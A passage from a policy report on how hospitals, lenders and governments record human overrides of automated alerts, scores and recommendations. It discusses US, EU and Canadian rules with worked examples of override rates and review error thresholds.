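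"Benefit outweighs risk" is of little use as a recorded reason, because a doctor could say it of almost any prescription. "Will monitor" is more useful because it commits the doctor to something that leaves evidence, such as a blood test. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 121 overrides that the researchers considered appropriate and in which the clinician had promised to monitor as recommended. According to the notes, the clinician had done so in 43 of them. In another 78 of the 496 sampled overrides, the clinician stated that the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the researchers found nothing in the notes to confirm it. Some of those patients may have told the doctor so in the consulting room, but an auditor could not tell.

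Clinicians rarely use free text to record the details of an override. In the same study, they typed an explanation for 3.6% of overrides and chose "other" for 19.7%. At the Saudi hospital with the 92% override rate, clinicians typed something in 0.6% of cases and selected no reason in 13%.

Requiring staff to explain an override does not ensure that they think about it. A hospital in Jeddah required a comment before staff could override its most serious alerts. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* reports 11,350 such overrides in the last four months of 2020, or about 93 a day. Staff were much more likely to respond appropriately to allergy alerts than to dose alerts, although both required a comment. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors had to enter a password to override a drug interaction alert (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues,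 2015, *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*). A password slows the override and helps establish who made it, but does not record the reason.

Compulsory reasons tend to become filler because the doctor wants to get back to the patient, the first plausible option closes the window, and usually nobody checks the answer. An auditor should treat the stated reason as the doctor's claim about the case and compare it with the notes where possible. Even hasty answers can be informative in large numbers. If hundreds of doctors report that their patients no longer take the drug in question, the hospital probably has a problem with its medication lists.

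### The US rule on feedback data

US rules already require certified health-record software to produce a basic record of interventions, at least for some alerts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) runs the federal certification programme. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part fully in several Medicare payment programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had it.

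ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out the requirement in 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). The software must let users give feedback on an alert and let selected staff export that feedback in a computer-readable format. The export must include at least the intervention (here, the alert), the action taken, any feedback from the user, the user, the date and the location.

These six items are a sensible minimum for counting overrides and finding the alerts that account for most of them, but they are not enough to judge whether an override was right. They omit the patient data that triggered the alert, the wording on the screen, the version of the rule and what happened afterwards. They also omit the patient's identity, so an auditor might struggle to find the patient's notes, the source that all the studies of appropriateness relied on.

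The "action taken" may also be vaguer than it sounds. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) leaves clinicians and developers to work out which actions the software should offer. One vendor's manual, CPSI's *DSI Dashboard and Feedback Report* (2024), describes statistics on alerts that the software triggered and that users acknowledged or commented on. A doctor can acknowledge a warning and then follow or ignore it, so a count of acknowledgements would not give an override rate.

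A more serious limitation is that the feedback duty covers only what ONC calls evidence-based interventions, such as alerts and warnings that appear during a clinician's work. It leaves out predictive ones, which ONC's *decision support* defines as technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify or recommend. A hospital's machine-learning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is predictive, so the rule doesn't require an exportable record when doctors disregard it. Yet predictive models need such records more than fixed rules do, because an expert can read a fixed rule and see why it fired, while a predictive model's weaknesses may only become visible through its record in use. The duty may also exclude the alerts that researchers have studied most, since basic drug interaction checks come under a separate certification requirement.

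In December 2025 the office, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing 34 certification requirements and revising seven, including this one. The proposal would keep the feedback paragraph and only renumber it. It would drop the "source attributes", which describe how a model was developed and tested, and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools (ASTP/ONC, 2025).

Its argument was partly about cost and partly about use. Developers had said that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read source attributes, and the office added that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened one. Anybody designing a record should take this seriously, because a record that nobody reads is hard to defend. But the evidence is rather weak, since hospitals had had the information for less than a year and the office cited no systematic survey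 of whether they used it.

ONC significantly scaled back its proposal in the final rule of October 2026, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). The final rule removed 14 requirements, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It still dropped the requirement for descriptions of AI models (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect in late December 2026, 60 days after publication.

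The feedback duty was therefore still in force in early December. It has probably survived, because ONC had not proposed to abolish it and a US agency generally has to invite public comment before removing a requirement. A hospital that depends on the export should still check the amended text. If the feedback duty and the deletion of model descriptions both stand, hospitals will keep their right to data on how staff respond to simple alerts but lose a source of information about more complicated systems.

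### Infusion pumps: what happened after the warning

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Many hospital pumps store a library of drugs with dose limits. If a nurse enters a dose above a "soft" limit, the pump gives a warning but lets the nurse confirm the dose. If the dose is above a "hard" limit, the nurse must change it. The pump's log typically records the dose entered, the limit it exceeded and what the nurse did next.

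That last item is valuable because it can make a stated reason unnecessary. Suppose a nurse means to set a rate of 5 millilitres an hour but types 50. The pump gives a warning, and eleven seconds later the nurse enters 5. The sequence strongly suggests that the warning alerted the nurse to a typing error, so nobody has to supply a reason. If the nurse confirms 50 instead, the log shows an override but doesn't show whether a doctor had ordered the high dose. Finding out requires comparing the log with the prescription, which is much easier if the hospital has connected its pumps to its health records.

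Nurses can often bypass the limits by running a pump without choosing a drug from the library. The pump has no limit to check, so it gives no warning and records no override. For example, a ward might run 1,000 infusions in a month, all through the library, and record 60 overrides. If staff run 400 of the next month's 1,000 infusions outside the library, overrides might fall to 36. A manager who looked only at overrides would see a 40% fall and miss that 40% of infusions had no safety check. The same could happen in an office where staff can decide cases outside the system.

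### Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions

Manufacturers and hospitals must also report serious problems with medical devices to an outside authority. Under 21 CFR Part 803, manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, and about any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They usually have 30 days to report after learning of the event. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, and may choose to report malfunctions.

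User error counts as one way a device can contribute to harm. If the nurse confirmed 50 millilitres an hour by mistake and the patient died, the hospital would have to report it. If the same mistake did not affect the patient, the hospital would normally not have to report it. It would also have nothing to report if the nurse heeded the warning, or overrode it correctly and the patient recovered because of the higher dose.

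Reports of this kind have an advantage over override logs because each one starts from a known outcome and reaches somebody outside the organisation. But they can't show how often overrides lead to harm, because they leave out the overrides that caused none. They also miss some software. US law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device, broadly where clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so the reporting duty does not cover many ordinary prescribing alerts. Even where the duty applies, an investigator who receives a report of a death after an override would need the pump's log to find out how many times nurses had safely overridden the same limit.

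## Lending: keeping the system's recommendation beside the human decision

When a US lender refuses someone credit, it has to give its reasons. If software scored the application and a loan officer made the final decision, the lender cannot write an accurate notice without knowing whether the refusal was based on the score or the officer's own judgment. Lenders therefore have a practical reason to keep the score beside the officer's decision. Bank examiners have been comparing the two since at least the 1990s.

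### The reasons a refused applicant receives

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It does not require a specific number of reasons, but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

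Suppose a bank's scoring system has a cutoff of 210, and a woman applying for a car loan scores 230. She loses the most points for high credit card balances but still passes. The loan officer then refuses the loan because she started her job six weeks ago. Under the commentary, the reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed, so the notice has to cite her length of employment, not her card balances.

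| Score | What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | The bank refused her on the score alone | The factors in the score, such as card balances |
| 230 | She passed, but the officer refused her over the new job | What the officer reviewed, such as length of employment |
| 200 | Her score fell in a band that the bank refers to an officer, who refused her | Both |

The commentary lets a bank choose the reasons for a low score by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. If the applicant who scored 180 got 20 points for card balances against an average of 45, and 30 for length of credit history against an average of 38, the shortfalls are 25 and 8, so card balances are the first reason.

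Software that prints notices automatically could make the same calculation for the woman who scored 230 and give her the same reason. She might then pay off her cards, apply again and be refused again on the officer's original grounds. To prevent this, the bank's records have to show that her score passed and that the officer refused her afterwards.

The bank can accurately give "length of employment" as its reason without explaining why six weeks is too short, and it need not tell her that the scoring system would have approved her. If she knew that, she could ask why the officer disagreed. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the bank to disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. She might therefore receive a list of score factors that mentions her card balances and a list of reasons for the refusal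 that mentions her job.

Under CFPB rules, the lender must keep the file for 25 months, or generally 12 for business credit. The text reproduced by BankersOnline covers the notice, the reasons and the information used to evaluate the application, so the file should include any recorded score that the officer considered. But the rule does not require the lender to mark the refusal as an override, so an examiner may have to infer this from the score, the cutoff on that date and the decision. For purely mechanical decisions, the CFPB lets lenders keep only the information entered into the system.

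The legal minimum of 25 months for keeping files is rather short for judging overrides. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, observed in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) that it can take 18 to 24 months to see whether accepted borrowers are creditworthy. A bank that deletes its files at 25 months could lose the reasons for an override soon after learning whether the loan went bad.

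### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason on its sample form if that was not the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

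The commentary still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor relates to creditworthiness, and it makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. However, lenders no longer have the bureau's advice on how this duty applies to such models.

A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the amended regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, meaning liability for a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. None of the three changes alters the duty to give reasons. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued on 27 May to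 challenge the amendments.

### High-side and low-side overrides

Credit examiners split overrides by direction. In a high-side override, the lender refuses someone who scored above the cutoff. In a low-side override, it approves someone who scored below. The OCC's 1997 guidance measured each against the applicants it could have affected:

high-side override rate = refusals above the cutoff ÷ all applicants above the cutoff

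low-side override rate = approvals below the cutoff ÷ all applicants below the cutoff

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank, of whom 600 score above 210 and 400 below. Officers refuse 30 of the 600 and approve 90 of the 400, so the high-side override rate is 5%, the low-side rate is 22.5%, and the combined rate is 12%. If 400 of the next year's 1,000 applicants score above 210 and 600 below, and officers override at the same high-side and low-side rates, they will make 20 high-side and 135 low-side overrides. The combined rate rises to 15.5% although the officers have not changed how they work.

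Banks could also lower their reported override rates by their choice of cutoff. Some sent applicants who scored between, say, 190 and 210 to an analyst and left them out of the override count. If that band held 100 of the bank's 400 low scorers, including 60 of the 90 who were approved, the bank would report 30 overrides out of 300, or 10%. The OCC considered this inappropriate and told banks to use the top of the band as the cutoff, which brings the rate back to 22.5%. Excluding these marginal cases makes little sense, because they are probably where an analyst's judgment matters most.

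Whether a decision counts as an override also depends on how the recommendation is defined. OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023) defines a high-side override as refusing an applicant who met the required score and every other criterion the bank applies systematically. Refusing an applicant whose score of 230 passes but whose debts exceed the bank's fixed limit is therefore not a high-side override. It was one under the 1997 definition, which was based only on the score. The 2023 handbook also counts charging a borrower more than the bank's policy indicates as a high-side override, and charging less as a low-side one.

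The 1997 guidance also grouped overrides by their basis. Policy overrides follow a special rule set by management. Informational overrides rest on facts the score left out, such as large deposits at the bank, and intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". The OCC expected banks to track how each kind performed and to phase out any they could not show to be effective. This test is practical for approvals, because the bank can see whether borrowers approved on intuition default more often than those approved on extra information.

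### Comparing overrides across groups

Fair-lending examiners use overrides to look for disparate treatment, which is treating similar applicants differently because of a characteristic such as race. *IV. Fair Lending*, the August 2025 examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), sets out one comparison for overrides that approve applicants the system would have denied and another for overrides that deny applicants it would have approved.

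Suppose a bank makes a low-side override, approving a white applicant with a score of 185 because she had been a customer for 12 years. The examiner looks for refused applicants from a protected group who scored at least as high and had similar grounds for an exception. If the bank refused a Black applicant who scored 198 and had been a customer for 15 years, it has to explain why.

Suppose the woman refused over her new job, a high-side override, is Black. The examiner would look for white applicants who had also just changed jobs and were approved with scores of 230 or less. The bank may have a good explanation for the difference, for example that a white applicant had moved to a better-paid job in the same profession. Without the scores and the officers' reasons, the examiner would not know which files to compare.

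Unlike most ways of judging an override, this method does not require the examiner to know whether anybody would have repaid. But it tests only consistency, and consistent decisions can still be bad. A bank that refused everybody with a new job would pass, even if most of them would have been reliable borrowers.

The OCC handbook advises examiners to consult specialists about a preliminary statistical analysis of whether loan officers override the system at similar rates across groups and apply overrides consistently. It lists warning signs of broad discretion, including excessive overrides and frequent use of "other" as the reason, which is also a weakness of hospitals' alert logs. Group comparisons are harder outside mortgage lending because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, so examiners may have to rely on proxies such as surnames.

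These comparisons concern disparate treatment, so they keep their legal basis despite the removal of disparate impact. They may still carry less weight with the CFPB, which reported in spring 2026 that it was now looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A pattern of unequal overrides is usually indirect evidence. Because the CFPB supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with the Act, the comparisons may count for least at the largest lenders.

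### Mortgage data that hold both decisions

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires many US mortgage lenders to report individual applications to the government. Since 2018 the data have included the result from any automated underwriting system the lender used. The best-known systems come from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. A lender enters the application, the system returns a result such as "approve" or "refer", and the lender's staff make the decision.

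An entry under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) can show that the system approved an applicant but the lender refused her, along with the lender's stated reason and the applicant's race, income and credit score. Lenders across the country report this in the same format, so HMDA is the closest existing model for a national log of human decisions on automated recommendations. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) used 2,067,993 applications from the 2018 data for just one common kind of home-purchase loan, and lenders had refused 6.5% of them.

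*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) uses the confidential version of the data to compare refusal rates for minority and white applicants. Risk factors in the data, such as credit scores and debts, explained most of the difference. After adjusting for them, a gap of one to two percentage points remained, or about 10 to 20 extra refusals for every 1,000 minority applicants.

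That gap could come from biased staff or from risks visible to the lender but missing from the researchers' data. The underwriting results helped separate these explanations. The systems do not use race, but they do use credit and financial details that HMDA leaves out. If minority applicants get fewer automated approvals than white applicants who look the same in the HMDA data, some of the missing details must differ between the groups. The researchers found this difference in approvals and concluded that it explained at least part of the remaining gap. A well-known study of Boston applications from 1990 had found a gap of about eight points after adjusting for risk.

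So staff discrimination seems to have contributed less to recent refusals than earlier work suggested, although the study does not rule it out at particular lenders. The study also uses the systems' assessments as a guide to risk. An algorithm that ignores race can still use inputs that disadvantage minority borrowers for reasons unrelated to whether they will repay, and comparing staff decisions with the algorithm's recommendations would not reveal this.

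HMDA data also fall short as a record of intervention. They do not identify the officer or show whether an approved borrower later defaulted. A lender that runs an application through the system several times usually reports the result closest in time to its decision, so the data can omit an earlier "refer" that staff turned into an "approve" by correcting the income. A refusal after an automated approval does not always mean that staff disagreed with the system, because the approval depends on the applicant's documents supporting the figures entered.

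The public version of the data leaves out the automated result and the credit score to protect borrowers' privacy, and many small lenders do not have to report the result at all. Congress did not specifically require lenders to report the automated result. The CFPB added that requirement by regulation and could remove it the same way.

### Following overridden ratings, officer by officer

EU banking law sets a stricter rule for banks that are allowed to use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold. These banks must examine how overrides turned out and who made them. If an officer moves a borrower to a safer grade, the bank can usually hold less capital against the loan, so regulators have a strong interest in whether the officer was right.

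Article 172(3) of the EU Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to:

- document when staff may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and who may approve it;
- record each override and the person responsible;
- analyse how the overridden exposures (mostly loans) performed, including a separate assessment for each person responsible.

The reference to inputs closes a loophole. An officer who thinks a rating is too harsh can either change it or enter a higher estimate of the borrower's income so that the system produces a better one. In the second case the system's output matches the final rating, so a log of outputs alone would show no override. The same could happen in the housing benefit example if the reviewer corrected the woman's salary and ran the claim again.

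A bank can learn a lot by analysing all its overrides together, but less about any one officer. Suppose an officer upgrades 40 business loans from a grade in which 4% of borrowers default within a year to one in which 1% do, and two of the 40 default within the year. If the loans are independent of each other, the chance of at least two defaults is about 6% if the new grade was right and about 48% if the original was. The result favours the original grade, but disciplining the officer over two loans would be harsh.

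If 20 officers had the same record, the bank would have 40 defaults among 800 upgraded loans. It would expect about 8 at the new grade and about 32 at the original grade, so the upgrades would almost certainly have been too generous unless something else, such as a recession, had raised defaults. The bank could check for that by looking at defaults among loans whose ratings nobody changed.

The Central Bank of Bahrain also requires banks to name the staff who approve overrides and to track the overrides' performance separately, but it does not require an assessment of each person. The Central Bank of the UAE requires banks to justify overrides of inputs and outputs and report them to the board. The risk management function must also review overrides used by business staff before they take effect. Advance review could stop a bad override before it leads to a loss, but it also delays justified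 ones.

Article 172(3) has two limits as a model for other decisions. It protects banks' solvency and gives the borrower no right to see the record or challenge the override. It also leaves out refusals, because a refused applicant never becomes an exposure.

### What US guidance used to ask about overrides

US regulators once gave broader advice. Joint guidance from the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve, which called it SR 11-7, covered virtually any model a bank might use. The regulators told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and to track and analyse how those overrides performed. They said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, was often a sign that the model needed revision.

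The second sign is much more informative, because if overrides repeatedly turn out better than the model's recommendations, staff know something that the model doesn't take into account. The guidance went too far in treating every override as an indication that the model had limitations or was not performing as intended, but its advice to track how overrides performed would have helped banks find out which ones were mistakes.

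On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the earlier guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new text has no passage on overrides. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and using such analysis to assess expert judgment where the model's design relies on that judgment. This recommendation does not cover an officer who departs from a finished model's result. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it.

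The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance, including the formulas for override rates. The fair-lending handbook is not on the bulletin's list of rescinded documents, so its definitions for comparing groups remain in place. Examiners therefore still have instructions for checking whether a bank's overrides treat groups equally, but the general guidance no longer covers whether overrides improve decisions. Banks can still check this themselves, and many have a financial reason to do so. The regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, which would be an obvious opportunity to ask about it again.

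### The EU right to human intervention in credit decisions

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a way to seek an override. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but generally not mortgages. Article 18 entitles applicants to human intervention if the lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, express a view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

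Under the directive, the right to a review applies if the assessment involved automated processing, so a lender can't avoid a review by showing that an officer approved the refusal. EU data protection law has a narrower rule, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, though after the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling in 2023 even producing a credit score can count as such a decision.

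This right would help the woman with the new job in a way the US notice would not. She could explain that she had moved to a permanent post after five years in the same profession and ask the bank to decide again, though the bank would not have to change its decision.

The directive requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and the information they rely on, but it does not require them to keep a record of each review or analyse how reviewers perform. Suppose 500 refused applicants ask a bank for a review and the bank changes ten decisions. To judge whether the other 490 reviews were genuine, a supervisor would need the original assessment, anything the applicant added and the reviewer's reasons in each case.

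## Impact assessments: deciding before launch what will be recorded

The bank can produce reasons for those 490 unchanged decisions only if it arranged to record them before the reviews began. An impact assessment, which sets out a system's risks and the organisation's plans for managing them, is a natural place to make these arrangements. The organisation completes it before using the system, when it can still change the software or the supplier's contract to get the log it needs.

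Canada's federal departments have had to do this since 2020 under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers decisions on matters such as benefits, visas and public service jobs. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover private companies, and Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that Canada still has no general AI law.

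### How the Canadian questionnaire produces a score

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data and about the effects on people account for 107 of the 169 risk points. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw score.
2. Add up the mitigation points.
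3. If the mitigation points reach 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 of the 77, deduct 15% from the raw score. Otherwise deduct nothing.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169, which gives the impact level.

| Level | Score | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | The system |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system |
| III (high) | 51–75% | Only a person |
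| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Only a person |

A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, where the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but incautious for risk questions, where not knowing about a danger lowers the score.

Departments complete the questionnaire when they start designing the system, stating what they will do, and again before launch, stating what they have done. They publish the second version and must update it if the system's functions or scope change.

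### What departments must say about overrides

An early version of the questionnaire included a question on whether overrides were possible. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* quotes it as "Does the system enable override of human decisions?", which is backwards if the aim was to let people correct the software. The spring 2025 list of questions, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), has no equivalent, but question 12.3.1 is about whether there is a process "to log the instances when overrides were performed".

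Several other questions concern the audit trail. They match the steps of a reviewed decision rather unevenly.

| Step | What the department must answer |
|---|---|
| Input | Does the audit trail hold information that could help explain the decision? |
| Recommendation | Does it hold every recommendation, and the version of the system behind each one? |
| What the reviewer sees | No question about the screen in a particular case |
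| The reviewer's action | Is there a process for logging overrides? |
| Final decision | Does the audit trail show the key decision points and the authorised decision-maker? |
| Later outcome | Does the department monitor changes in the system's performance? |

A department that could truthfully answer yes to all of these would have a better log than most of the logs in the earlier sections. It would keep every recommendation as well as every override, so an auditor could calculate an override rate. But question 12.3.1 takes only a yes or a no. A department could answer yes whether it records only the date of each override or also the officer's reasons and the evidence behind them.

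The answer to the override question can also affect the score in an odd way. Suppose a benefit system has a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. Suppose also that the department's other mitigation answers earn 60 points and the override question is worth two points.

- If the answer is no, the department has 60 of the 77 points, or 78%. It gets no deduction, and the system stays at Level III.
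- If the answer is yes, it has 62 points, or just over 80%. The raw score falls from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II.

Because the department promised to log overrides, it is exempt from the rule that a person must make the final decision. The system could then refuse claims by itself, which would leave few overrides to log. This can happen with any system that has a raw score between 51% and 58%. In other cases, the two points for promising a log usually make no difference, because a department with 40 mitigation points is too far below the threshold for them to matter, and one with 70 would pass without them. It would be simpler to make the log compulsory and give no points for it.

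### A duty to document overrides

In November 2024, the Government of Canada proposed requiring departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct problems. The draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would also require that people be able to override the system's decisions at all four levels. At Levels III and IV, they would have to review its output for accuracy and appropriateness.

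According to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page, the secretariat planned to publish the amended directive in late spring 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for complying with Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems. The government's assessment page, updated in May 2026, cites subsections that fit the draft on publication, reporting and access to suppliers' software, so much of the draft seems to be in force. Other subsection numbers differ from the draft's, so a department should check the final wording on overrides before designing its log.

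The secretariat's slides, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), present the new duty as a way to document "system failures". This is a little worrying because overrides can also be mistakes, as most of reviewer B's were in the first section. Somebody has to check which overrides were right before anyone acts on them.

Another proposal would require departments, at Level II and above, to tell a refused client how officers used the system's output. To do this accurately, a department would have to keep the recommendation and some account of what the officer did with it, even when the officer agreed. The proposal may therefore improve the record more than the duty to document overrides.

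### Who checks the promise

William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, relies on published impact assessments as his main public source of information about the systems that help decide his clients' cases, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. He can learn from a yes to question 12.3.1 that the immigration department has a process for logging overrides, but not how often officers override the system or whether their reasons are any good.

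Official checks also happen mostly before launch. From Level II upwards, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows academics, unions and advocacy groups to act as reviewers, which could bring in people with reason to be sceptical. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system from the Treasury Board. Under the 2024 draft, a senior official would send the secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive, again before launch, when the override log is still empty.

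After launch, the department monitors its own outcomes and publishes information on how effective the system is. The secretariat would monitor how departments implement the directive and publish a yearly summary of their reports. Neither the 2023 directive nor the draft requires anyone outside the department to examine the override log. This is a serious gap, because a promise about records is easy to make and earns points on the questionnaire.

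### The European and Californian assessments

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists these deployers as public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to assess insurance risks. The benefit office and the bank in the earlier examples would both have to make this assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses AI to choose its staff generally would not.

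Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how it will carry out human oversight in line with the provider's instructions for use, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. It does not require evidence that reviewers can catch errors, or a plan for recording what they do, although the Act has separate logging duties. A deployer could meet the oversight requirement by writing that a trained officer will review each refusal.

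The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results. This is better than publication alone because the authority has powers to investigate. But CECU calls the exercise a self-assessment with few procedural requirements, and Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment before the system goes live. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in June the EU postponed the obligations for systems in this category to 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). There are therefore probably few completed assessments to judge it by.

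California's privacy regulations require businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. The business must describe the system's logic and output, how it will use that output to make the decision, and the safeguards it plans. Mondaq's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* explains that this requirement covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business whose staff genuinely review each recommendation may therefore not need an assessment on this ground, though it might need one for another reason, such as its use of sensitive data.

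This is the opposite of the Canadian approach, and it gives businesses a reason to say their staff are properly involved, since they can then avoid the assessment in which they would have had to explain how the decision works. A business needs good intervention records to support that claim only if someone challenges it. Even when a business must do an assessment, it routinely sends the California Privacy Protection Agency only a short submission stating how many it did, with an executive's attestation. It hands over a full report only if the agency or the state's attorney general requests it.

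### Green's objection to relying on human oversight

All three regimes let an organisation describe its human oversight without showing that it works. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, considers this a basic mistake. In 2022 he published a survey of 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, including Canada's rule on final decisions. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that staff be free to depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

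Green objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart, and he finds little evidence that explanations or instructions to use judgment solve the problem. He also objects that the requirement gives flawed systems unearned legitimacy. An agency can defend a system that would be unacceptable on its own by pointing to the officer who signs each decision. If something goes wrong, the agency can also easily blame the officer, even though it chose the software and set the caseload.

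His second objection depends on the first, because a reviewer who reliably caught errors would give a risky system some real legitimacy. The evidence for the first is more mixed than a blanket rule would suggest. Wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, but the people reviewing default judgments caught most of the AI's mistakes. Given such results, it is unsafe to assume either that oversight will work in a new setting or that it will fail.

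Green's alternative handles this variation well. He would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. A benefit office, for instance, could take 500 old claims that experts had already settled and give them to its staff with the system's recommendations, on the real screen and at the normal pace. It could then compare the errors left after review with the errors in the recommendations alone.

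The office should also compare both with its existing process. Caseworkers without software also make mistakes, and the office didn't have to prove their accuracy before hiring them. If it rejected a system because review caught only half the system's errors, it might keep a manual process that makes more errors.

### Why a test before launch goes stale

The test shows only how the office worked on the day it was done. Staff who know they are in a trial are likely to read more carefully than they will during routine work a year later. By then, managers may have raised the caseload and the supplier may have replaced the model.

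Human review that reduced errors in a test can increase them once the system improves, even if the reviewers perform just as well. Suppose they correct half of the system's errors and wrongly change 2% of its right recommendations. At launch, 80 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewers correct 40 of them and wrongly change about 18 right ones, so errors fall from 80 to 58. The supplier then improves the model until only 20 in 1,000 are wrong. The same reviewers now correct 10 and wrongly change about 20, so errors rise from 20 to 30.

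In general, if *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of right recommendations that they spoil, review reduces errors only if

*p* > *s* / (*c* + *s*).

The threshold here is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%. The office passed its test at 8% but would fail at 2%, even with no change in its staff.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective. The EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A test before launch cannot establish whether oversight will have that effect on later decisions, which is a strong reason to keep records from live use.

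Live records can't replace the test, though. They show a failure only after people have lost money or a job because of it, and an agency could cite a large log as proof of oversight, just as it now cites the officer's signature. The benefit office needs the test to decide whether to launch, and then uses the records to find out when the test result no longer holds. Its assessment could state the 3.8% threshold and commit the office to repeating the test after each new version of the model, or sooner if expert checks on a sample of live cases suggest that the system's error rate is close to that figure.

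## What the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log

The benefit office can act on that threshold only if its software records enough about live cases. The EU AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to keep a log but, with one exception, does not specify whether the log must show what the reviewer did.

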